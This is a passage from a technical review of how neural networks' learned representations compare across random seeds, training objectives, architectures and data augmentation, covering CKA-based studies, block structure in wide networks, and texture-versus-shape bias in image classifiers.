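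The models later converged well on frequent tokens and function words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they finished further apart than they were before training. An average over running text gives little weight to the words on which the models disagree most. This uneven convergence may also explain why the larger models' predictions moved closer together while their multiple-choice answers did not, since answers to science questions often depend on content words.

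These are differences in behaviour, and Fehlauer and colleagues did not measure how far the models' representations differ. The evidence on size is also weaker than one might expect from the number of models. Judging by the seed numbers, the five runs at 410 million parameters include one of the two outliers that van der Wal and colleagues identified, and four of the ten possible pairings involve that run. If anything, this would make the largest models look less alike than they normally are.

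### Layers that are specific to one run

In some large image classifiers, many consecutive layers have nearly identical representations, but those representations are very different in networks trained from other random seeds. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained residual networks (convolutional networks in which shortcuts carry activations past some of the layers) of many depths and widths on CIFAR-10, with ten seeds for each configuration. They compared all layers using linear CKA and found these uniform stretches, which they call the block structure, in networks that were very deep or very wide.

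Every run of a sufficiently large network had such a block, but its content differed from run to run. Across seeds, layers outside the block were somewhat similar, while layers inside it were highly dissimilar. In a smaller network without a block, corresponding layers from different seeds were nearly as similar as they would be within a single network. The larger networks were still more accurate. A 38-layer network without a block reached 93.8% accuracy, and one ten times as wide, with a block, reached 95.7%.

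Whether blocks appear depends on a network's size relative to the amount of training data. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and removed training images, blocks appeared in narrower networks too. They traced the blocks to the first principal component, the direction in which a layer's activations vary most. Inside a block, this direction accounts for most of the variance, and each layer passes it on to the next. Much of the block seems redundant, since removing some of its layers hardly affected accuracy.

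Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith later explained why this direction differs between seeds, in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022). They measured how far each test image lies along it. Most images lay close together, but a small group lay orders of magnitude further out than the median. In one run of a 164-layer network, the images in this group had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same network they had white ones. Plain blue images strongly activated the first network but not the second, and plain white images did the reverse.

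Removing the 10% most dominant images from the comparison eliminated the block in all three runs examined, and in one of them removing 1% was enough. Since the networks were unchanged, the block in the CKA scores came entirely from a minority of the inputs. The difference between seeds is still real, because background colour is a property of the images and each network had learned to respond to a particular colour with unusually large activations. But a low CKA between two such networks is weak evidence of how they represent the other 90% of the images.

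This kind of divergence can also be avoided. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the first principal component accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance. The block disappeared, representations became more similar across seeds, and accuracy did not fall. Starting from pretrained weights also made runs more alike, as did Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes parallel branches of the network.

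### Do larger networks agree more?

Two years before the first paper on blocks, Morcos and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained five networks at each of 13 widths and found that wider networks were more alike across seeds. More accurate networks were also more alike, with a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and the distance between networks. They always compared 128 randomly chosen filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in an image) to keep width from distorting the comparison. This should, if anything, make wide networks look less alike.

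| | Morcos and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| Networks | 11 convolutional layers, up to 7 times the standard width | residual networks of 14 to 164 layers, up to 10 times the standard width |
| Layers compared | the final layer | all layers |
| Inputs compared | training images | test images |
| Images per training step | 32 | 128 |
| Measure | PWCCA (weighted CCA) | linear CKA |
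| Larger networks | more alike | highly dissimilar inside the block |

Neither the task nor the amount of data can explain the conflict, because both groups used the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images. Network size relative to the amount of data is a better candidate, but it isn't a sufficient explanation. Going by the layer sizes that Morcos and colleagues list, their widest network had over 300 million weights, or more than 6,000 per training image. If an excess of weights always made the final layer diverge, it should have done so in that network.

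The measure probably accounts for part of the conflict. One can write linear CKA in terms of principal components as

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²),

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th component of one network, uᵢ is the list of the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1, and μⱼ and vⱼ are the same for the other network. Suppose that each network has two components, with variances of 9 and 1. The large ones respond to different background colours and are uncorrelated, while the small ones are identical. CKA is then 1/82, or about 0.01. PWCCA weights the components less steeply and would give 0.25 if each neuron followed one component. Both measures register a difference, but CKA makes the networks look almost unrelated.

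Still, the measure can't be the whole explanation, since CKA between seeds rose with network width in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. In a CIFAR-10 example from that paper, the first two principal components were similar across seeds. Linear CKA between seeds therefore falls sharply only if the networks' main directions differ, which depends on the training and the layer examined.

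Morcos and colleagues looked only at the final layer in their width experiment, where the labels constrain the representation most directly. In their comparison of true and shuffled labels, the networks with true labels became more alike again in the last two layers. In Mehrer and colleagues' experiment with AlexNet, shared variance similarly recovered from 62% to 84% just before the output. Morcos and colleagues also used fewer images per training step, and Nguyen and colleagues found that reducing this number from 128 to 16 greatly weakened the blocks. The two results are therefore probably compatible. Wide networks can agree near the output even if some intermediate layers respond most strongly to an arbitrary property of the images. Testing this would require applying both measures to every layer of the same networks, with and without the dominant images.

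For language models, the effect of size also depends on the setting. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models agreed more across training runs on hundreds of billions of tokens, but the larger BERT varied more when fine-tuned on a small dataset. Size relative to data may explain this contrast, because a large model has more ways to fit a small dataset. It can't explain why the smallest models trained from scratch agreed least, since they had the most text per parameter. Huh and colleagues' capacity argument fits that case better. Agreement between seeds may therefore be lowest in models that are too small for the task or too large for the data.

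These from-scratch language models have at most 410 million parameters, far fewer than the models in the strongest claims of convergence. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models trained from different seeds on 210 billion tokens, but its intermediate checkpoints were not publicly available when they wrote.

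## Changing the training objective or the architecture

Controlled training runs can show the effect of a new objective or architecture if that effect is larger than the difference between runs that vary only in random seed. Even in controlled runs, one factor rarely changes alone, because a new objective often needs a different training recipe.

The factors are much harder to separate in surveys of published models. In one survey of 64 image models, for example, all the models trained on a dataset called ImageNet-21k had learned from category labels, and all those trained on billions of images had learned from captions. When a survey finds that models with the same objective resemble one another, it can't show that the objective is the reason unless it also includes models that differ only in their objective.

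### Objectives and the last layers

The mildest way to change an objective is to keep the task and change only the loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors during training. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, did this with nine loss functions, training eight copies of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet with each. The standard choice, softmax cross-entropy, is

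L = −log [ exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ) ],

where zₖ is the network's score for category k and c is the correct category. Only differences between scores matter here, since adding 5 to every score leaves L unchanged. Squared error instead pulls the correct score towards a fixed value and all other scores towards 0. The two losses reward the same answers but make different demands on the layer that produces the scores.

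Networks trained with different losses had highly similar corresponding layers through most of the network, as measured by linear CKA. Consistent differences appeared only in the last third, where two softmax networks with different initial weights were much more similar to each other than a softmax network was to one trained with another loss. Differences in initial weights alone therefore don't account for the divergence in these layers.

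| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Car models, frozen features | Car models, whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 15.3% | 91.4% |

These late differences matter for new tasks. In the frozen-features test, a simple classifier had to identify car models from the activations just before the output. Networks with ImageNet accuracies within one percentage point ranged from 60% to 15% accuracy on this test. Fine-tuning the whole network removed the gap, as expected if the earlier layers were similar. Kornblith and colleagues found that every loss that gave higher ImageNet accuracy than softmax cross-entropy also packed the images of each category more tightly together, which discards differences that another task may need. Mehrer and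 colleagues had found that the seed determines much of the arrangement within categories, and the loss function affects how much of that arrangement survives.

Removing the labels is a larger change. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, makes two randomly altered versions of each image and trains the network to recognise which versions belong together. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compared SimCLR with supervised training on CIFAR-10, using the same residual architecture and three seeds for each method. The representations were similar in the intermediate layers and diverged rapidly in the last few. Near the output, the SimCLR representations became increasingly insensitive to the alterations, while the supervised ones became sharply more similar to the labels. In both kinds of network, a linear classifier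 could still separate the categories increasingly well with depth.

How similar the intermediate layers appear depends on where one records the activations. Each block of a residual network computes an addition to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. Grigg and colleagues found that networks trained with the two objectives had similar sums, but that their additions were similar only in the earliest layers.

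The networks in this comparison differed in more than their objective. The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes through the data on heavily altered images, while the supervised ones trained for 300 passes on mildly altered images. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), the source of the Anna Karenina scenario, also found that SimCLR and supervised networks differ more by CKA than networks that differ only in their random seed. Networks assembled from parts of both still worked well, however.

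Studies comparing different self-supervised methods conflict. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) reports that representations from several methods resembled one another about as much as those from separate runs of a single method, whereas Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022) had found low CKA between methods. Tuning may explain some of the conflict. *On the duality* used a retuned version of SimCLR, since the original performed significantly worse than the other methods, and differences caused by poor tuning could be mistaken for differences caused by the objective.

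### One world, seven tasks

Huh and colleagues argue that training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this in a small artificial world made up of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Park trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on arbitrary city numbers and the answers to geometric questions, without showing them the coordinates. The tasks included calculating the distance between two cities and determining whether two line segments between cities cross.

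Models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. The distance task produced thread-like structures, the angle task a two-dimensional surface, and the compass task separate fragments. CKA also varied substantially between seeds for the same task. A linear probe, a simple model trained to read a property from the activations, could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of the models. Evidently, a probe can read the same information about equally well from quite different geometries.

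After training on two or three tasks, even models with no task in common became much more alike, with average CKA reaching about 0.85 in the later layers. The random seed also made less difference. This is good evidence that adding tasks can make representations more similar, but the setting favoured that result because every task was a function of the same two coordinates, so one compact representation could serve them all. Park also notes that a full test of the Platonic hypothesis would need several architectures.

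Differences between tasks mattered even after joint training. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and taught it about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the model learned about the cities mainly through distances, it could not use them in the other tasks. Learning about them through angles helped considerably across all tasks. Transfer between two tasks tended to be weaker when models trained on each task alone had dissimilar representations, and models trained only on distances had particularly unusual representations.

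### Predicting the next word or restoring a whole text

Controlled comparisons of training objectives are rare for large language models. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, comparing three published models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 predicts the next token. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which learns to restore a whole sequence from a corrupted one. Dream is also a diffusion model, but its training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

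Goel and colleagues measured how much the activations change from one layer to the next within each model. In LLaDA, the activations of consecutive layers among the first 13 had a cosine similarity above 0.95, so these layers barely changed the direction of the vectors. Qwen2.5 had no similar run of layers. LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school mathematics when they skipped six layers, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42% with four skipped. Dream's layers closely followed Qwen2.5's pattern despite its diffusion training.

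The contrast concerns how the models distribute work over their layers and doesn't measure how similar their representations of the same text are. Goel and colleagues attribute the contrast to the objective, but they know of only one diffusion model of this size trained from scratch, and it differs from Qwen2.5 in more than its objective. The result for Dream is easier to interpret. Training with a new objective did not erase the structure left by the earlier one, so a model's current objective may be a poor guide to its representations.

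### Does similarity on one dataset predict similarity on another?

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tests whether similarity scores between 64 image models depend on the images used to compute them. Of the models, 30 were supervised, 20 were self-supervised and 14 were trained to match images with text. The images came from 23 datasets, which ranged from everyday photographs to satellite images and tissue samples.

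1. Compute linear CKA on one dataset for all 2,016 pairs of models.
2. Do the same on a second dataset.
3. Correlate the two lists of scores.
4. Repeat this for all 253 pairs of datasets.

The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. A correlation of that size means the scores on one dataset account for about 57% of the variance in the scores on another. Pairs of models that look most alike on ImageNet will therefore often look relatively alike on other datasets, but with many exceptions. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores, so it would still be 1 if every CKA score fell by half on the second dataset.

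The image-text models were the most similar to one another, but the self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities across datasets. The similarities between supervised and image-text models were the least consistent. The paper suggests that labels and captions teach a network particular categories, which suit some test images and not others. Another explanation it offers is that the layer recorded in self-supervised models may lie further from the training task.

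Kornblith and colleagues' results make that second explanation plausible. If objectives mainly affect the last layers, a survey that records one layer near each model's output will find a larger effect of the objective than a survey of the middle layers.

To separate the objective from the architecture, the paper used six reference models that combined each of the three objectives with a convolutional and a transformer architecture. The pattern persisted across both architectures. But this control did not hold the training data constant, because none of the image-text models in the survey had trained on ImageNet. A separate test compared four convolutional architectures, each trained once on ImageNet and once on the scene dataset Places365. The networks trained on scenes had more consistent similarities. The paper suggests that a narrow domain permits fewer solutions than a dataset as varied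 as ImageNet. It also cites Conwell and colleagues (2024), who found that training data may influence similarity more than architecture or objective does.

The similarity between capable models' representations also depends on the test images. Pairs of accurate models generally had similar representations on datasets confined to one kind of object, such as flowers or pets, but many had a low CKA on ImageNet. There may be several ways to correctly classify photographs of varied objects in varied surroundings. A study of convergence that used only flowers would therefore appear to support the Platonic hypothesis more strongly than one that used ImageNet.

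### Attention and convolution

A convolutional layer combines each position in an image with its immediate surroundings:

yᵢ = Σ_δ W_δ x_{i+δ},

where x_{i+δ} is the vector at a position δ steps away from i, and δ covers a small window. The weights W_δ are the same everywhere in the image and don't depend on what it shows. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, can combine all positions:

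yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ).

V is a fixed matrix, but the share aᵢⱼ that position j contributes to position i depends on the vectors qᵢ and kⱼ, which the layer computes from the image. One attention layer can carry information from one edge of a 14-by-14 grid to the other. A convolutional network with 3-by-3 windows needs 13 layers to do this, unless it shrinks the grid along the way, as most do.

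*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) used CKA to compare the layers of a vision transformer (ViT) with those of a residual network (ResNet). The lower half of the ResNet's 60 layers matched roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT, and the upper half matched roughly the next third. The final third of the ViT had no close match. The ResNet's layers fell into distinct stages, while the ViT's lower and higher layers resembled each other more closely. The ViT's lower layers attended to both nearby and distant positions, and its higher layers mostly to distant ones.

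Comparing only layers at the same relative depth would therefore understate how much the two architectures share. Which layers correspond also depends on the amount of training data. According to *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023), a ViT trained on little data needs more of its layers to reach representations like those of a ResNet. In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026), the middle layers of a ViT already reflected which objects tend to occur together, while a ResNet reached a comparable level only in deeper layers.

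These differences hardly appear in the survey of 64 models. The models showed no clear grouping by architecture, and similarities were only slightly less consistent between convolutional networks and transformers than within each family. The survey used one late layer per model, so it couldn't detect whether two architectures build up their representations at different depths. It also didn't measure behavioural preferences, such as a reliance on shape over texture.

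### Transformers and state-space models

In language models, the main alternative to attention is the state-space model. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, but a state-space model such as Mamba carries a summary of fixed size, hₜ, which it updates at each token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ.

Mamba and FalconMamba process each token using a summary of the earlier ones, so anything the summary drops is unavailable to later tokens. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared these models with the transformers Pythia and Falcon, in pairs of about the same size that use the same tokenizer.

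The overall geometry of the activations differed markedly. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a disproportionate share of the variance, while the state-space models spread the variance more evenly across directions. The best evidence that attention causes this dominant direction comes from Jamba2, which alternates between attention and Mamba layers. The direction's share of the variance rose after each attention layer and fell steadily over the Mamba layers that followed. Differences in training data or objective can't explain this pattern, because it occurred within a single model.

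The dominant direction seems to carry little of the models' factual knowledge. Removing the directions with the most variance made facts harder to read from both architectures to a similar degree. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also found that the two architectures had similar neighbourhoods at corresponding depths, with a high mutual kNN for 10,000 tokens of general text and k = 10, where chance would give about 0.001. Some of this overlap may come from the inputs, since a repeated word enters a given model as the same vector each time.

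They also compared the models with CKA, after rescaling the activations to have the same variance in every direction. CKA was low on general text but much higher for sentences about one kind of fact, such as people's occupations. This contrast is weaker evidence than the neighbour results. With equal variances, CKA on general text is essentially the average squared canonical correlation, so directions that carry mostly noise count as much as any others. There were probably also far fewer inputs for a single kind of fact than for general text, and CKA rises by chance when there are fewer inputs. Permutation calibration would show how much of the contrast remains after correcting for this.

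In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) found no systematic divergence between the features of a small Mamba and those of a small Pythia, but called the result preliminary.

### Familiar and unfamiliar matter

Scientific models make it possible to compare the effects of architecture and training data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take chemical formulas written as text as input, and others take the positions of atoms in space. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations closer to those of the best model, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

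The inputs affected which models resembled one another. Most of the models that take atomic positions as input were trained on OMat24, a collection of inorganic materials. On structures from this collection, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was closer to an EquiformerV2 model trained on the same data than to an eSEN model trained on another collection. The weaker models diverged from one another, and each appeared to have learned its own partial solution.

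On large molecules unlike anything in that collection, the models' representations grouped by architecture instead. Almost all the models performed poorly, and their representations contained nearly the same limited information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto architecture-imposed representations that lack important chemical information. Untrained networks can also score as highly similar, so agreement on unfamiliar inputs may reflect what the models have failed to learn.

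The models' representations had more similar nearest neighbours on the familiar materials, but more similar overall geometry on the unfamiliar molecules. The models could therefore appear to converge either more or less outside their training data, depending on which measure was reported.

MACE-OFF was an exception to the trend with accuracy. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations had little in common with those of the other good models. It did worse than one of them on a broader chemical test, which is consistent with its having learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of inputs.

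A change in training can also have a similar effect to a change in architecture. Some of these models are built so that rotating a molecule does not change its predicted energy. One version of Orb V3 is not built this way, but is penalized during training when its predictions change under rotation. Its representations aligned strongly with those of the models that are, while those of a version trained without the penalty aligned only weakly.

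### Which factor matters most

Few studies measure the effects of objective and architecture on the same scale. *MOSAIC* (2026) does so for models that analyse microscope images of tissue, using six groups of models and seven similarity measures. In every group and on every measure, models with the same objective were more similar than models with different objectives. On average, this effect (0.076) was larger than that of a shared architecture. At one magnification, models with the same architecture had a lower linear CKA than models with different ones. Objective and architecture are again confounded in one dataset, where the only supervised model was also the only purely convolutional one.

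Data and objective are also hard to separate in principle. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that labelling the same images differently creates a different task. Its experiments vary the overlap in data and in tasks, which Ben-Artzy and Schwartz summarise as the main drivers of similarity it found.

Current evidence suggests that a model's training data and objective both affect its representations more than its architecture does. The controlled evidence is clearest for the objective, though it comes mostly from image classifiers and mostly from their last layers. The scientific models and the work of Conwell and colleagues suggest that training data may matter even more, but most surveys can't separate its effect from that of the objective. Architecture most strongly affects the overall geometry of language models' representations,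 the depth at which image models form their representations, and how models represent inputs unlike their training data. None of these studies varies all three factors independently with several seeds for each combination, so it remains uncertain whether data or objective matters more.

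## Data augmentation and the choice between texture and shape

Data augmentation changes the training data and, in effect, the training objective. Before each training step, a program alters the images at random, for example by cropping, rotating, blurring or recolouring them, but keeps their labels. If T is a random alteration, f the network and L the loss, training minimises the average of

L(f(T(x)), c)

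over all alterations and all images x with their categories c, instead of the average of L(f(x), c). A network that recognises a cat in colour but not in grey has a higher loss than one that recognises both, so training on grey copies pushes the network to ignore colour. Whoever chooses the alterations therefore chooses which differences between images should not matter.

Alterations can also remove information that the network would otherwise use. The usual practice on ImageNet is to cut out a random part of each image, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. A crop that small from a photo of a cat may show only fur but is still labelled "cat", so the network has to learn to recognise cats by their fur.

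### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, devised the standard test of whether a network classifies images by texture or by shape. They took 160 photographs of objects and 48 images of textures, from 16 categories, that all four networks they tested had classified correctly. They then used style transfer to give the objects textures from other categories, producing 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) gave the ordinary photograph of the cat a 71% probability of being a tabby, but gave the cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

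The test's main result is the shape bias,

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of images that the network assigns to the category of the shape, and N_texture the number that it assigns to the category of the texture. In a later experiment, for example, a ResNet-50 chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The formula leaves out the remaining 39.9% of the images, for which the network chose neither. Papers also aggregate the results differently. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, usually reports the median of the categories' shape biases, so its figures are not directly comparable with this one.

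People had a shape bias of 95.9% in the original experiment. The networks' shape biases were much lower and varied considerably: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the architecture was responsible by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicts the category in the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet. To check this, they trained networks that use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct category was among these networks' top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10% of the stylised ones.

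A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. It had the same architecture, objective and labels as the ordinary ResNet-50, so the difference in shape bias came from the images. However, it was less accurate on ordinary photographs, scoring 60% compared with the ordinary network's 76%.

### Cropping as a cause

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, attributed much of the texture bias to ordinary augmentation. They suspected that random crops make shape unreliable, because a crop often shows only part of the object. When they used the centre of each image instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and three other architectures changed in the same direction. They then added further alterations one after another:

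| Training of ResNet-50 (cumulative) | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The networks in the first three rows are almost equally accurate, yet their shape bias ranges from 19.5% to 30.7%. ImageNet accuracy evidently doesn't determine which cue a network relies on. However, making shape the dominant cue reduced accuracy, perhaps because texture helps distinguish the many dog breeds in ImageNet.

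Hermann and colleagues also compared the effect of augmentation with that of the training objective. SimCLR, a self-supervised method that learns to match altered versions of the same image, produced a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. Removing the labels does not explain this increase, because supervised training with SimCLR's augmentation and training schedule produced a shape bias of 40.4%. Studies that attribute differences between SimCLR and supervised networks to the objective need this control, which the comparison by Grigg and colleagues lacked. The objective still had some effect, since two other self-supervised methods produced shape biases of 32.3% and 14.4%. Replacing convolution with a local form of attention hardly changed the shape bias (20.2% against 23.2%).

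Networks that make these different decisions may still represent the same information. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the shape and texture categories of cue-conflict images from the activations of texture-biased networks. Near the end of ResNet-50, the classifiers identified the shape in 66% of cases and the texture in 81%, where chance was about 6%. In the convolutional layers of AlexNet, they identified shape more accurately than texture. Their accuracy for shape then fell in the last layers, so part of the texture bias arises close to the output.

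### Suppressing cues instead of setting them in conflict

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute both the test and its conclusion. In the cue-conflict images, the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat, so texture takes up more of the image than shape does. Style transfer also copies colours and pieces of contour, so a network that seems to rely on texture may be responding to these. The human participants answered by clicking on outline icons of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue a network follows when cues conflict need not be the one it depends on in ordinary images.

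Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid of tiles and shuffle them. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges reduces texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. They tested twenty people and a range of networks on 800 images from the same 16 categories. The figures below are accuracies as a share of the accuracy on the original images:

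| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 depends far more on local shape than on texture in this test. Modern training, which uses stronger augmentation and regularisation and a longer schedule, removes much of that dependence without changing the architecture. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, comes closest to people.

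The disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would count the contour of each bottle as local shape. A network that classifies a cat as an elephant because of wrinkles on the cat may count as texture-biased under the first definition and as reliant on local shape under the second. In both studies, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 relies more than people do on small-scale detail, whether that detail is called texture or local shape.

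Suppression has its own weaknesses, several of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Shuffling tiles creates artificial edges, and the filter leaves some texture behind. Some modern training recipes alter images in ways that resemble shuffling, so part of the improvement from 28% to 62% may come from familiarity with such images. A network can also lose little accuracy when either of two cues is removed, because the other is enough.

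*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises both approaches. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A higher shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become worse at recognising textures rather than better at recognising shapes. The cue-conflict images are also ambiguous. When people were asked to name the texture in them, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shapes.

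Kim and colleagues built a new test from images of clear shapes and clear textures. A network scores 1 if it ranks the correct category first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. The texture score of a standard ResNet-50 made up 0.49 of its combined score for the two cues, whereas the cue-conflict test had put its texture preference at 0.77. The new figure depends on the categories, which the researchers chose because either shape or texture identifies them clearly, so it is weak evidence of how ResNet-50 weighs the two cues in ordinary photographs.

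Their comparison of 32 ResNet-50 networks trained with different strategies shows how much the measured preference for shape or texture depends on the test. In the cue-conflict test, adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to mislead the network, increased shape preference more than methods intended to promote it, but it had no significant effect on preference in the new test. Augmentation that mixes images or masks parts of them made networks better at recognising both cues, an improvement that a ratio between the two doesn't measure.

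### Newer vision and vision-language models

Large models rely more on shape than the early ImageNet networks did, but they still differ widely. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) applied the cue-conflict test to vision-language models, in which a language model answers questions about the output of an image network. When the models had to choose a category from a list, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. A version of CLIP, the image network used in many of them, had a shape bias of about 60% on its own. These figures are for systems from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, since replaced by newer ones.

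Gavrikov and colleagues could also lower the shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72% by changing only the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. Since the weights stayed the same, the image network's output must have contained enough information about both texture and shape to support either kind of answer. Shape bias is therefore an unreliable guide to the representation in such systems.

Several results link training with language to greater use of shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), image networks trained with the help of language relied much less on texture than standard ones in a cue-conflict test with small images. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in both OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models. DINOv2 models learned from images without text, so language may help but is evidently not necessary.

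Networks with similar accuracy can also differ in how they combine the parts of an object. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of images in which the same 16 square tiles are arranged to form two different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model gets credit only if it recognises both, so it can't succeed by identifying individual tiles. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about 1 in 81 pairs.

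Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. Their results show that models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy can differ greatly in how often they recognise both images in the pairs. A vision transformer trained on labels had an accuracy of 76.4% and recognised both images in 23.6% of the pairs. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images and text, had an accuracy of 75.0% and recognised both in 77.8%. The two models differ in training data as well as in objective, so this comparison doesn't identify the cause.

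Training on stylised images raised the shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can apparently learn to ignore texture without becoming much better at relating distant parts of an object. Doshi and colleagues also restricted which parts of the image could exchange information inside two transformers. When each patch in the middle layers of a DINOv2 model could attend only to patches within two steps, the anagram score collapsed. Blocking attention to these nearby patches instead had hardly any effect. Restricting attention to nearby patches disrupted the label-trained transformer less, so the two models also differ in how they process images.

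### Paths through shape space

He and colleagues directly measured how augmentation affects the geometry of a representation. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different types and amounts of augmentation, and recorded the activations for 10,000 unaltered test images. Unaltered images are the stricter test because training on noisy images should lead a network to place a noisy frog near a clean one, but it needn't change the positions of clean frogs, trucks and cats relative to one another.

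By shape distance, networks trained with similar amounts of noise had similar representations, and as the noise increased, the representations moved along a smooth path away from that of the network trained without noise. A simple linear model could predict from a network's representation how much noise it had been trained with, even for networks not used to fit the model. This order appeared only after He and colleagues rotated the representations to align them, even though all the networks in this test had the same random seed.

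The comparison with the seed baseline used noise confined to a square patch of each training image. Above a noise level of about 0.2, the noise had a larger effect than a new seed. The test covered a residual network and a vision transformer, with three seeds each. The paths for the three seeds were separate but had similar forms, so the effect of augmentation was at least partly systematic.

He and colleagues then compared eight types of augmentation, each at four strengths: rotation, shear, cropping, blanking out a square, changing the colours, removing them, and two kinds of noise. If V₁ and V₂ are the directions from the unaugmented network to two augmented ones, the angle between them is

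θ = arccos [ ⟨V₁, V₂⟩ / (‖V₁‖ · ‖V₂‖) ].

An angle of 0 degrees means that both augmentations change the representation in the same way. The average angles between types of augmentation ranged from about 60 to 81 degrees. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would almost certainly be very close to 90 degrees apart, so He and colleagues suggest that the types may have partly similar effects.

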